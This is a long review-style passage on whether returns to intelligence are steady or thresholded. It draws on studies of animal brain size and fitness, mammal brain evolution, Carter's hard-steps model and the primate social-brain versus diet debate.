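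In the final model, the logarithm of the odds of success rose by about 1.9 for each unit of log relative brain size. Doubling brain size at a given body size would therefore multiply the odds by about 1.8 if the brain measure uses base-10 logarithms, or 3.8 if it uses natural ones. This would raise the success rate from the overall 77 percent to about 86 or 93 percent. The standard error is a third of the estimate, so the effect could be considerably smaller or larger. Sol and others had found the same pattern in 2005 for more than 600 introductions of birds.

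Amphibians and reptiles show a similar but less consistent pattern. In *Smart Moves* (Amiel, Tingley and Shine, 2011), which covers 561 introductions, species with larger relative brain size were more successful in six of seven world regions. In three of those six, the estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero effect, partly because two of the regions had only one or two recorded failures. In the seventh, Australasia, smaller-brained species did better. Amiel and colleagues suggest that food there may be too scarce to support an organ that uses so much energy. They also point out that a larger brain might help a frog or lizard by improving its senses or coordination without making it more intelligent.

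Drake (2007), cited by Kotrschal and colleagues, found that the success of introduced fish species was associated with parental investment and fecundity, but not with brain size. Relative brain size also did not predict which parrots established breeding populations in the United States, according to *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success*. Only the time since a species first arrived had a significant effect. The parrot analysis was quick and left out the number of birds released and the local climate, so it is weaker evidence than the global studies.

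Extinctions offer another test of how animals cope with change. Between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, many large mammals died out as the climate shifted and humans spread. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared 50 of these extinct species with 291 living ones, using braincase volume as a measure of brain size. When they treated every species as independent, the living species had brains 83 percent larger than extinct species of the same body size. The gap fell to 53 percent when they allowed for differences between orders, and to 14 percent when they used the full family tree.

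Most of the 83 percent therefore reflects differences between whole branches of the family tree. Ground sloths, armoured glyptodonts and giant marsupials all had small brains, and their orders lost nearly all their largest members. They also lived mainly in South America and Australia, where the extinctions were worst, so something about those continents may explain part of the pattern. The remaining 14 percent is still statistically significant. Body size predicted extinction more strongly than brain size did, and adding brain size to the model raised *R*² only from 0.81 to 0.84. Dembitzer and colleagues found no difference in the rate of brain evolution between survivors and extinct species. They infer that the survivors had evolved large brains earlier, for other reasons, and only later benefited from them by chance.

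These comparisons cover a much wider range of brains than any study of a single species, and at least for mammals and birds, they suggest that larger brains helped well below the human level. But none of them measured intelligence, and a single trend fitted across all brain sizes can't distinguish steady returns from a jump.

### Do large brains lengthen lives?

Survival in the wild tests the cognitive buffer under more ordinary conditions, without unusual upheavals. In *Big-brained birds survive better in nature*, Sol, Székely and colleagues (2007) used records of adult mortality from more than 300 wild populations of 220 bird species. Birds with larger brains for their body size were more likely to survive, as Scientific American's *Being Bird-Brained Is Not So Bad* reported. Minias and Podlaszczuk later found that relative brain size also predicts maximum lifespan across 384 bird species,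 but it accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation, compared with the 13 percent they quote for mammals.

The stronger link between brain size and lifespan in mammals may have little to do with intelligence. According to Minias and Podlaszczuk, Barton and Capellini found that species whose brains grow more before birth have longer pregnancies, and those whose brains grow more after birth nurse for longer. Once they allowed for the length of pregnancy and nursing, adult brain size was no longer related to lifespan. The expensive brain hypothesis predicts this result if large brains slow down the whole course of life. Long life could also favour the evolution of large brains, because a long-lived animal has more time to use what it learns.

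Parrots have unusually long lives and large brains. *Coevolution of relative brain size and life expectancy in parrots* (Smeele, Conde and colleagues, 2022) used them to compare the two hypotheses, estimating life expectancy in 217 species from zoo records of 133,818 birds. If slow development explains the long lives, the link between brain size and life expectancy should disappear once the model includes development time and clutch size. The estimated effect of brain size fell only from 0.22 to 0.18 in standardised units, and to 0.16 in a smaller sample with known ages of first breeding. Development time had no clear effect.

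Zoo parrots have keepers to feed them and no predators, so a clever one has few chances to save its own life. Their lifespans can still be evidence that intelligence protected their ancestors. When few members of a species die from outside causes, more reach old age, and selection more strongly favours bodies that last. A long life in captivity could therefore be inherited from ancestors that avoided danger in the wild. This is a plausible inference about the past, but Smeele and colleagues acknowledge that their result also fits the idea that long lives gave parrots time to learn difficult ways of feeding. The evidence for a cognitive buffer is still better in parrots than in mammals, where slow development accounts for the link with lifespan.

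### Large and small brains in hard winters

A simple version of the cognitive buffer hypothesis predicts that birds in harsher and less predictable places should have larger brains. *Environmental variation and the evolution of large brains in birds* (Sayol, Maspons and colleagues, 2016) found this trend across more than 1,200 species. But the trend is an average, and harsh places can have both large-brained and small-brained birds. Grouse, for example, live all year in some of the coldest and most variable places on Earth, and they have some of the smallest brains of any birds for their size.

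Fristoe and Botero (2019), in *Alternative ecological strategies lead to avian brain size bimodality in variable habitats*, divided the world into six climatic regions and examined the distribution of relative brain size in each, using 1,280 species of non-migratory birds. In most regions the distribution had a single peak, at intermediate brain sizes. In the regions with the harshest and most variable winters it had two peaks, one for large brains and one for small, with almost no species in between. To test whether this was due to chance, they drew 10,000 random samples of the same number of species from the worldwide list, and such a pattern hardly ever appeared. Birds that breed in the same regions but leave for the winter had a single peak.

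The small-brained residents eat buds, twigs and conifer needles, which remain available above the snow but require a large gut that uses a lot of energy. They tend to have large bodies, which retain heat and store fat, and they produce many young, so their numbers recover quickly after a bad winter. Large-brained residents depend on richer food, which they may hide in advance or find by changing how they forage, and they raise fewer young. A bird with a medium-sized brain may do worse than either, because it can't supply enough energy for the large gut and isn't clever enough to do without it.

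So a slightly larger brain can help some birds and harm others in the same habitat. It would probably make a grouse less fit, but it might benefit a bird that already relies on its intelligence. Fitness then has two peaks with a valley between them, rather than rising steadily with brain size for all birds. The valley lies far below human intelligence, and it comes from competition between brain, gut and reproduction, not from a sudden jump in what a brain can do.

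A lineage might also avoid the valley by evolving a large brain in a milder climate, where medium-sized brains are common, and then moving into a harsher region. Fristoe's earlier work supports this route. According to Birding Wire, he found that large brains help birds survive in variable places but often evolved in stable ones. Sayol and colleagues' reconstructions fit better with brains growing as birds moved into seasonal regions, although they don't rule out the opposite order. The random draws in Fristoe and Botero's test also count each species separately, so if many of the small-brained species are closely related grouse, a single ancestral adaptation could account for much of the lower hump.

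### Slopes at separate points

Studies of individual animals mostly measure how fitness changes with ability near the species' current level, where the slope should be nearly flat at equilibrium. Suppose birds with a memory score of 60 survive best, and most of the population scores between 50 and 70. Birds at both ends do slightly worse, so a researcher finds no overall correlation between memory and survival. The researcher could not conclude that memory is useless, since a bird that scored 10 might starve. The researcher also could not tell how a bird would fare with a score of 200, which no bird has ever reached.

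An ability can be essential to a species without affecting which of its members survive. If every member can solve the problems it meets, differences in test scores won't predict deaths, even though the species might die out without the ability. In social animals, one well-informed individual can also lead a whole group to food, so less able companions benefit too. The many null results that Madden and colleagues counted are therefore weak evidence against a large total return to intelligence. They are better evidence about the value of the next small gain in ability than about the combined value of all the earlier gains.

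Combining these separate slopes into one curve would require similar tests and fitness measures in many species. In a 2025 review, Sol and colleagues propose a large collaboration to do this. Existing studies use different tests, whose scores have no common unit, so a strong effect in lemurs and a weak one in magpies wouldn't show how returns change with intelligence. According to Fichtel and colleagues, the grey mouse lemur was the only wild primate in which researchers had linked individual cognition to fitness by 2023.

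They also cite two studies of people. In a Chinese population, cognitive function predicted the risk of death, and in Sweden, men with higher intelligence scores tended to have more children. But modern people already have whatever abilities separate humans from other apes, and they live with medicine and farming. A threshold just below the human level would lie between the lemurs and these people, and there are no measurements of this kind from wild monkeys or apes, which fall in that range.

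## Brain size across the mammal family tree

If a slightly larger brain nearly always increased fitness on balance, brains should have grown in most mammal lineages, regardless of diet or habitat. Some nineteenth-century palaeontologists thought fossils showed this. The Marsh–Lartet rule, named after two of them, holds that relative brain size has tended to increase throughout mammalian evolution. If extra intelligence brought little benefit until a lineage came near the human level, most brains should instead have kept pace with body size or grown and shrunk without a trend, with perhaps one lineage evolving a much larger brain.

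Neither prediction is strict. Even under steady returns, large drawbacks can stop a brain from growing. Growth is more informative than a lack of growth. If brains grew in many lineages far below the human level, the extra tissue must have benefited those animals, although the benefit could have been sharper senses or better coordination instead of intelligence.

### One curve for all mammals

To estimate the expected brain mass at each body mass, Venditti and colleagues fitted this equation to their 1,504 mammals:

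log(brain mass) = *a* + *b* × log(body mass) + *c* × (log(body mass))²

If *c* is zero, the curve is the traditional straight line. The estimate was −0.019, so the slope falls by about 0.04 with each tenfold increase in body mass. A single curve fitted the data better than a separate straight line for each order (a large group of related species, such as bats or primates), and the curve did not differ significantly between orders.

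The bend is slight, but it can create false trends. A straight line that matches the curve for a small mammal predicts a brain about 19 percent too large for a descendant a hundred times heavier. The descendant would seem to have lost relative brain size, even if its brain was as large as the curve predicts.

Several older findings may be errors of this kind. Biologists had found different slopes in different orders and had looked for differences in selection or brain growth to explain them. A single curve produces the same pattern because it is steeper for orders of small animals than for orders of large ones. Biologists had also found shallower slopes among closely related species than among distant relatives. Venditti and colleagues argue that the curve, together with a general tendency for mammals to get larger over time, explains this without any lag between body and brain evolution.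 An earlier explanation was that bodies evolve quickly and brains take millions of years to catch up, which would mean that a small relative brain size might be only a temporary stage. Venditti and colleagues also want researchers to recheck previously reported links between relative brain size and behaviour, ecology or life history.

The cause of the curve is still uncertain. The curve remained when Venditti and colleagues accounted for resting energy use in 572 mammals, so it probably isn't due to large animals running short of energy for their brains. The team also found a similar curve in 1,182 species of birds.

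In their 2025 follow-up, Baker and colleagues looked for the cause of the curve within species, using 376 vertebrate species with measurements from at least ten individuals each. Within a typical species, larger individuals have larger brains, but the slope tends to be shallower in species with larger bodies. When the model included these differences within species, the comparison between species no longer showed a curve. However, among the species with positive slopes, body size accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation in slope, and what makes the slopes shallower is unknown. The curve relates brain size to body size, so its flattening isn't evidence of diminishing returns to intelligence.

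### Three orders with a trend

Venditti and colleagues then used the curve to study how relative brain size changed along the branches of the mammal family tree. Their model treats evolution as a random walk with one background rate, but lets each branch evolve faster or slower than that. It multiplies each branch's length by its relative rate, so a branch that lasted ten million years at three times the background rate counts as thirty million years. Adding up the scaled lengths from the root of the tree to a living species gives the total amount of change in that species' history.

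This total can reveal a trend. If relative brain size had risen and fallen at random, species with more total change would be no more likely to have large brains for their bodies than small ones. If the species with the most change also have the largest brains for their bodies, most of the change must have been upward.

Venditti and colleagues found an apparent upward trend across mammals as a whole, but when they let the trend differ between orders, only rodents, carnivores and primates showed one. It was about twice as steep in primates as in rodents. The remaining mammals had no significant trend, even when pooled, so the Marsh–Lartet rule doesn't hold for mammals in general.

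In primates, brain mass increased along more than 80 percent of branches, while body mass increased along fewer than 65 percent. The brain figure is for absolute mass, so it doesn't mean that relative brain size grew on that many branches. Both figures also come from reconstructed ancestors, and the model used to reconstruct them already included the upward trend, so the figures illustrate the trend but don't independently confirm it.

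On the branch leading to humans, relative brain size evolved at 23 times the background rate. In a random walk, the typical amount of change is proportional to the square root of the rate, so the change on the human branch was about 4.8 times (√23) what would be typical for a branch of that length.

The human rate was extreme, but some others came close. The branch leading to Temminck's mouse, a small African rodent, had a rate of about 21, and the branch leading to the two living species of elephant had a rate of about 16. A shrinking brain can also produce a high rate, because the rate measures the amount of change and not its direction. The human branch stands out because its rapid change was an increase and began from a primate brain that was already large.

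These results are hard to reconcile with a strict threshold near the human level. Rodents and carnivores never came close to that level, yet their brains tended to grow larger relative to their bodies. The results also count against the simplest steady view, in which a larger brain is a net benefit to almost any mammal. The relative brain size of bats, for example, evolved about 2.5 times more slowly than the background rate, perhaps because of the demands of flight. If so, a bat could benefit from intelligence as much as a rat, but it would have to carry the extra weight in flight.

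Venditti and colleagues trace the size of the human brain to a change at the origin of primates, followed by more than 55 million years of sustained growth. They suggest that primates either escaped some constraint on brain size or entered a cycle in which larger brains and new behaviour each favoured more of the other. The first would change how hard it was to support a larger brain, and the second would change the returns to having one. A family tree of brain sizes isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

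### Bodies before brains

Reconstructions based on living species can be badly wrong. An earlier comparative study inferred that relative brain size rose after the mass extinction that killed the dinosaurs 66 million years ago, but it did not directly include any fossils from the Paleocene, the ten million years that followed. *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* (Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues, 2022) tested this inference with newly discovered skulls from New Mexico and Colorado. Brains rarely fossilise, but the inside of a skull preserves their approximate shape, so researchers can estimate the volume of the brain and some of its parts from X-ray scans. The team added 34 scans, half from the Paleocene and half from the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago), to existing data.

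Relative brain size fell in the Paleocene because bodies grew faster than brains did. This happened independently in several groups that are now extinct, including pantodonts and taeniodonts. In the early taeniodont *Onychodectes*, the neocortex covered only a small area on top of the brain, according to *A Digital Endocranial Cast of the Early Paleocene (Puercan) ‘Archaic’ Mammal*. The later taeniodont *Ectoganus* had a more extensive neocortex.

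During the Eocene the trend reversed, and relative brain size rose, again independently, in early carnivores, primates, rodents and both main groups of hoofed mammals, one of which includes whales. The neocortex and a region that helps control eye movements grew most. Meat-eaters and omnivores became more encephalised than plant-eaters, which they had not been in the Paleocene.

Bertrand and colleagues attribute the sequence to competition. The extinction of the dinosaurs left many niches empty, and mammals could fill them by growing larger without becoming more intelligent. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) reports the team's view that a large brain would probably have been a disadvantage just after the extinction, unless an animal needed it to find food. As the niches filled, mammals had to compete with one another, and a larger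 brain became worth the energy it used.

If so, the fitness return depends heavily on an animal's competitors, predators and prey. The same improvement in hunting or escape might help little in an empty forest and a lot in a crowded one. Brains grew little relative to bodies for ten million years and then grew much faster, which could be mistaken for a threshold in intelligence even though the change was in the surroundings. Larger-brained mammals were more likely to survive the much later extinctions that Dembitzer and colleagues studied. This opposite pattern fits the account, since by then the world was crowded and humans were among the competitors.

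Researchers infer competition only from the timing, and no one can test the intelligence of extinct mammals such as pantodonts. Bertrand and colleagues suggest that much of the extra brain tissue in Paleocene mammals controlled larger bodies, so the animals may have been about as intelligent as their smaller ancestors. Part of the fall in relative brain size could also come from the curve in the relationship between brain and body size, because bodies were growing quickly. Venditti and colleagues cite Bertrand's and Dembitzer's studies among those whose explanations may be unnecessary given this curve.

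Relative brain size has fallen in other lineages too. It rose and fell several times among whales, according to *Recurrent loss of HMGCS2 shows that ketogenesis is not essential*, and even the human genus includes *Homo floresiensis*, whose brain was about as large as an ape's. Brains shrink when animals with smaller ones are fitter, so the returns to intelligence, whatever they are, don't outweigh the disadvantages of a larger brain everywhere.

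### Clever animals outside the primates

Some of the cleverest animals are only distantly related to humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, date the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses to at least 560 million years ago. This ancestor was a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Humans last shared an ancestor with crows and parrots about 300 million years ago, and with elephants about 100 million years ago.

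Octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles, and they use tools, remember, and communicate by sight. Without training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in mirrors. They are comparable to great apes, according to one review that Shulman and Bostrom cite. In each case much of the ability must have evolved separately, because the shared ancestor was far simpler.

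Fossils give some idea of when large brains evolved in mammals. The ancestor of all whales had a brain about 1.4 times the size expected for its body, while in dolphins the ratio has reached 3.7. *Recurrent loss of HMGCS2 shows that ketogenesis is not essential* dates the dolphins' increase to some time after a gene loss 50 to 47 million years ago. *Moeritherium*, which split from the other relatives of elephants about 43 million years ago, had a brain about a fifth of the expected size. Mahon gives living elephants a ratio of 1.1 to 2.4. The exact figures may depend on how the ratios are calculated, but elephant brains must have grown greatly relative to body size.

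These dates put an upper limit on how long each lineage has been near its present level. Dolphins can't have reached it more than about 50 million years ago, and elephants probably not more than 43 million, but both could have reached it much later. The dates of the shared ancestors are even less useful for crows, parrots and octopuses, since they show when the lineages separated, not when either became clever. Octopus history is especially hard to recover because their soft bodies rarely fossilise.

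On the steady reading, birds, molluscs and several kinds of mammal all gained from becoming cleverer, though they started from very different brains and ways of life. It is hard to see why intermediate intelligence would have evolved so often if it were useless.

The threshold reading starts from the fact that none of these lineages developed farming, writing or industry. Perhaps they all reached roughly the same level of intelligence and then met a barrier that only humans crossed. This threshold would be weaker than one below which intelligence is useless. Returns would be good up to about the level of a crow or an elephant, poor for some range above that, and then very high.

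The missing dates matter because a lineage that reached its present level 30 million years ago and stayed there probably met some obstacle, while one that arrived two million years ago may still be rising. Even a long halt needn't mean that the returns to intelligence had run out. Dolphins have no hands, a crow's brain has to be light enough for flight, and an animal that dies young has little time to benefit from learning. "Roughly the same place" is also imprecise, since cognitive tests can't put an octopus and an elephant on a common scale.

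Shulman describes three possibilities in a set of slides. Human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily once nervous systems exist. Or it may require a very unlikely step from the level of a chimpanzee, crow or octopus. Or the distant ancestor of all these animals may have had, by luck, a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. In the third case, many lineages would become clever on Earth, but few would on other planets.

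### Why one human-level species shows so little

The fact that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight is poor evidence that the path wasn't very difficult. Shulman and Bostrom examine this inference because some writers use it to predict that engineers will soon build human-level AI. It is undermined by an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some worlds contain anyone to observe them. Suppose a smooth path leads from simple nervous systems to human-level intelligence, and most planets with life follow it. Or suppose only one such planet in 10^1000 produces human-level intelligence, through extraordinary luck. In both cases, everyone who asks how difficult the path was lives on a planet where intelligence evolved.

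How much people should infer from their own existence is disputed. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if tails, a thousand. A woman who knows this finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she reasons as if she were a random member of whichever group exists. She was certain to be in the first ten rooms under heads but had a one in a hundred chance under tails, so she puts the probability of heads at 100/101.

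Under the self-indication assumption, her existence also favours possibilities with more people in them, so tails seems a hundred times likelier than heads before she learns her room number. Learning that the number is low then favours heads by the same factor, which brings her to even odds.

The self-indication and self-sampling assumptions give very different answers about how easily intelligence evolves. Under self-indication, human existence is overwhelming evidence that it evolves fairly easily, because there would then be vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that many people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The same reasoning would make anyone who thought there was any chance of infinitely many observers like them certain that those observers exist. Under self-sampling alone, the fact that humans evolved favours neither an easy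 path nor a lucky one, because all observers would find that their own species had evolved intelligence.

Evidence from outside the human line is less vulnerable to observer selection bias. Observers must have ancestors that became intelligent, but they need not share a planet with clever octopuses or crows. The existence of these animals is therefore evidence that evolving from a simple nervous system to their level of intelligence isn't extremely unlikely, at least on Earth.

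This evidence has gaps. All these animals inherited nervous systems that may have evolved only once, and their common ancestor may have had some obscure feature that made later intelligence possible. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages, but all use proteins inherited from a shared ancestor. Crows and octopuses may also think in ways that wouldn't lead to human-level intelligence however far they evolved. The evidence also doesn't show what lies between an elephant's abilities and a human's.

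### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter proposed another way around the selection effect, based on the timing of human evolution. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, roughly halfway through the Sun's main lifetime of 10 billion years. Carter compared this lifetime with the average time that intelligence would need to evolve if nothing cut the process short. If the average were much shorter, intelligent observers should usually find themselves on younger planets. It would be a coincidence for the two times to be about equal, since the evolution of intelligence and the life of a star seem unrelated. Carter therefore preferred the remaining possibility, that intelligence usually needs much longer to evolve than a planet has. On the rare planets where it does evolve, it would then tend to appear fairly late.

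In Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), a hard step is a necessary event so rare that its expected waiting time is much longer than the time available. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the consequence with an example from the economist Robin Hanson. Someone has one hour to pick five locks by trial and error, with expected times ranging from 36 seconds to a hundred hours. Nearly everyone fails, but among the few who succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time, whether the expected time was one hour or a hundred, because anyone who took longer ran out of time. The time left over is also about the same on average as the time spent on each hard lock.

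The same reasoning gives an estimate of the number of hard steps. If there are *n* of them, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*^*n*. Among planets that succeed within a habitable period *T*, the average time of success is:

*n* / (*n* + 1) × *T*

That leaves *T* / (*n* + 1) of the habitable period still to come. Dividing the time already used by the time remaining gives *n*.

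The estimated number of hard steps depends heavily on how long the Earth will stay habitable. Carter at first assumed that life could last as long as the Sun's main lifetime and proposed only one or two. Later models gave land plants only about another billion years, which, with 4.4 billion years already gone, raised the estimate to between four and five. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, modelled how plants respond to heat and falling carbon dioxide and found that they might last up to another 1.86 billion years. This lowers the estimate to about 2.4. But fewer steps don't necessarily make intelligence common, because even one could be almost impossible.

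The model also makes it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred recently, because in a successful history the steps fall at random times and two are unlikely to come close together. If there were five hard steps and humans completed the last, the chance that any of the other four fell within the final six million of 4.4 billion years is about half a percent (4 × 6 / 4,400). Shulman and Bostrom conclude that there has very probably been at most one hard step since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

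This still leaves room for a threshold. Carter's two original candidates were the genetic code and "the final breakthrough in cerebral development". Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend a similar pair, the genetic code and symbolic language. They argue that a code and its interpreter are useless without each other, so the two have to arise together. For example, a word helps nobody until listeners understand it. On this view the barrier is language rather than general intelligence, and crows and elephants would not cross it however clever they became. They present this as a conjecture. Language could also have developed more gradually, from simple signals that were already useful.

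### Were the steps hard at all?

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) questions whether there were any hard steps. It considers the five most popular candidates: the origins of life, of photosynthesis that releases oxygen, of complex cells, of animals and of *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once, which is the main reason for thinking it improbable.

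Mills and colleagues offer two other explanations for why an evolutionary step might seem to have happened only once. The first lineage to succeed may block others by taking the available food and space or by changing the environment. Or the step may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out and leaving no recognisable trace. For example, the ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this was a unique event until they learned that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing independently, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had lived and died out a billion years ago, scientists would almost certainly never have known about them.

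Both explanations could apply to humans. Other hominins or primates might have evolved human-like intelligence if humans hadn't already occupied the niche. Mills and colleagues also point out that tool use, problem solving and many other human abilities exist to some degree in other animals.

They explain the late arrival of humans by changes in the Earth itself. Judging by the highest permanent settlements, people need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level. The atmosphere has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 percent of the Earth's history. If so, humans couldn't have appeared much earlier, and Carter was wrong to assume that the planet's whole history was available for their evolution.

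Oxygen levels can explain why no large-brained animal lived two billion years ago, but not why human-level intelligence took another 400 million years once there was enough oxygen, or why only one lineage reached it. In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a reply to Mills and colleagues, Hanson accepts that any of the steps might have had to wait for the right conditions. But he finds it a remarkable coincidence that, as the hard-steps model predicts, the gaps between the steps are similar to one another and to the time life on Earth has left. He also thinks a model without hard steps needs some other explanation for why the universe looks empty. Mills and colleagues say they have not disproved hard steps. They propose to test their alternative by observing planets around other stars, where signs of life and perhaps technology should be common if no step is very unlikely.

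Any species able to study its own evolution will find that its ancestors became more intelligent, so the long growth of primate brains is weaker evidence than it seems that high intelligence evolves easily. The trends in rodents and carnivores don't have this problem, because we don't descend from them. For the same reason, crows, elephants and octopuses are better evidence than apes that intermediate intelligence can be worth having.

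The lack of a second species with human-level intelligence is weak evidence for a barrier to evolving it. If the first such species usually takes over the niche or drives its nearest rivals to extinction, it will be alone even if that level of intelligence is easy to evolve.

A hard step is also different from a thresholded return. One very unlikely mutation could open a path on which every later gain in intelligence was equally useful. The fitness benefit of intelligence could also rise sharply at a level that lineages reach easily because the brain tissue needed reduces fitness only slightly. Carter's argument limits how many improbable events the human line went through, but not how much each gain in intelligence added to fitness.

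## Social life or food as the cause of large brains

Primate brains grew relative to bodies for more than 55 million years, so the benefits of larger brains must repeatedly have outweighed the energy they used. Most biologists think the main benefit was either in handling the demands of group life (the social-brain hypothesis) or in finding, remembering and extracting food (the ecological-intelligence hypothesis). Which hypothesis is right matters for the shape of returns, because rivals, unlike fruit trees, can become cleverer in response.

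### Rivals, allies and fruit trees

In the 1960s the primatologist Alison Jolly observed that lemurs in Madagascar lived in groups much like those of monkeys but showed far less skill with objects. She concluded in 1966 that social life had come first and that primate intelligence had developed within it. Ten years later the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey argued that a primate's hardest problems come from the other members of its group, who compete with it and can respond to what it does. If animals that outwit their companions leave more young, their descendants will have cleverer companions to outwit. Humphrey compared this process to a ratchet. Later writers called this view Machiavellian intelligence and took deception as the clearest sign of such intelligence.

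The anthropologist Robin Dunbar gave the social-brain hypothesis its best-known form in 1992, with more weight on cooperation. According to Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, predators make it safer to live in a group, and a primate needs a large brain to keep the group together. Group members get hungry and tired at different times, which quickly breaks up herds of hoofed animals. Monkeys and apes stay together through bonds between particular individuals, which they maintain by grooming, and some have to stop feeding when the others want to rest.

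On the ecological side, Tim Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey reported in 1980 that relative brain size in primates varied with diet and with home range, the area an animal uses. Katharine Milton compared two monkeys from the same forests, spider monkeys, which eat mostly fruit, and howler monkeys, which eat mostly leaves. In a 1981 paper quoted by Smithsonian Magazine, she wrote that spider monkeys have to search an area more than 25 times as large because fruit is patchier, and that their brains are more than twice the size. Sue Parker and Kathleen Gibson emphasized extracting food rather than memory. In the late 1970s they proposed that intelligence and tool use evolved in primates that had to get seasonal foods out of shells, bark or soil.

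Each hypothesis has some evidence from individual animals. Dunbar and Shultz cite long-term studies in which female baboons with more social partners lived longer and had more young. For food, they cite Altmann, who studied six female baboons and found that those whose diets as yearlings came closest to the ideal mix of energy and protein later survived longer and had more offspring. Neither result measures intelligence directly, and a female could have many partners or a good diet because of her mother's rank.

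### What a regression can separate

Most of the dispute concerns comparisons between species. A typical analysis fits an equation like this one to data on many primates, while allowing for their shared ancestry:

log(brain) = *a* + *b*₁ log(body) + *b*₂ log(group size) + *b*₃ (share of fruit in diet) + error

The coefficient *b*₂ describes how brain size varies with group size among species with the same body size and diet. If *b*₂ is 0.1, a species with groups twice as large has a brain about 7 percent larger (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07). A coefficient clearly above zero shows an association between group size and brain size that body size and diet don't explain.

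A correlation between group size and brain size doesn't show which came first. Living in large groups might select for large brains, or species that already have large brains might be able to manage larger groups. Diet is even more ambiguous. Fruit might select for large brains because it is hard to find, it might supply the energy for brains that grew for another reason, or species that already have large brains might find it easier to exploit. All three would make *b*₃ positive.

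The equation is also unreliable when predictors vary together. Fruit-eaters tend to have large home ranges, so if either diet or home range is measured badly, some of its effect will be attributed to the other. Measurement is often bad. A comparative study uses one number per species for each variable, even when the variable differs widely within the species. Powell, Isler and Barton, in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates* (2017), note that groups of yellow baboons ranged from 8 to 44 animals within one study population, and that estimates across baboon populations vary about 20-fold for group size and 100-fold for home range.

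### Groups or fruit

In 1992 Dunbar compared 38 primate genera using the neocortex ratio, which is the volume of the neocortex divided by the volume of the rest of the brain. Genera with higher ratios lived in larger groups, but the ratio showed no relation to the share of fruit in the diet. Thirty years later Dunbar and Shultz, in *Four errors and a fallacy* (2023), fitted the same kind of relation to 25 species of monkeys and apes:

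log₁₀(group size) = 0.02 + 3.34 × log₁₀(neocortex ratio)

A species whose neocortex is twice the volume of the rest of its brain should live in groups of about 11, and one whose neocortex is three times the volume should live in groups of about 41.

Alex DeCasien began to doubt this account as a doctoral student. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, she recalls finding one study in which monogamous primates had the largest brains and another in which species where both sexes have several mates did. Both were presented as support for the social-brain hypothesis. The studies used different species, and far more brain measurements had since become available.

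*Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (DeCasien, Williams and Higham, 2017) compared more than 140 species, where earlier studies had used at most 43. It left out humans as an outlier. After allowing for body size and ancestry, it found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while group size, social system and mating system did not predict brain size. It suggested several possible reasons, including the need to remember places and extract food, and the extra energy in fruit. DeCasien told Smithsonian Magazine that energy couldn't be the whole explanation, because it can support a large brain without making it useful. She also expected that social life had played a part and that all these traits had evolved together.

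### Cause or constraint

Dunbar replied in the same article that the comparison was a mistake, because diet constrains brain size whereas sociality is a cause of it. On this view, a species that needs a larger brain to live in larger groups must also find richer food to fuel it. Dunbar also objected that DeCasien and colleagues had measured the whole brain instead of the neocortex.

Dunbar and Shultz later reanalysed the data and, unlike the earlier analysis, found a group-size effect. Group size and fruit-eating both predicted brain size, with standardised slopes of 0.113 and 0.096. This supports the social hypothesis, but fruit-eating was linked to brain size nearly as strongly as group size was.

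They then made group size the outcome. Brain size predicted it strongly, and fruit added nothing, with a slope of −0.001. Dunbar and Shultz argue that analyses like these, read with the right causal structure, favour groups as the cause and diet as the constraint. But the opposite order would produce the same pattern. If foraging selected for larger brains, and larger brains then let primates manage larger groups, diet would not help predict group size once brain size was known. Brain size is in the middle of the causal chain in both accounts, so these regressions can't show whether the chain began with group size or diet.

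Dunbar and Shultz prefer path analysis, which combines several regressions into a diagram of causes. In their diagrams, group size is linked to the neocortex, while eating fruit is linked to the parts of the brain below it. Powell and colleagues answer that path analysis can't discover causes because it only arranges correlations to fit causal assumptions the researcher already has, and that it is just as vulnerable to poor data.

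The constraint view treats fruit only as fuel, so it predicts that brain size follows diet more closely than home range. Powell and colleagues found the reverse, which suggests that ranging over a large area either demands something of the brain or goes with some other trait that does. But Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* that leaf-eating had shrunk primate brains more than fruit-eating had enlarged them. Leaf-eaters need large guts, which compete with the brain for energy, so this result fits the constraint view well. The evidence is not strong, however, because the standard errors on the leaf-eating effect were about as large as the effect.

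Dunbar and Shultz also reinterpret the self-control tests that MacLean and colleagues gave to many species. Self-control may help an animal choose food, but it may also help it stay with a group that wants to rest. In their analysis, brain size predicted self-control, which in turn predicted group size, while no such path led to diet. This analysis can't establish the order of events either, and both kinds of data are available for few primates.

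### How the answer changes with the data

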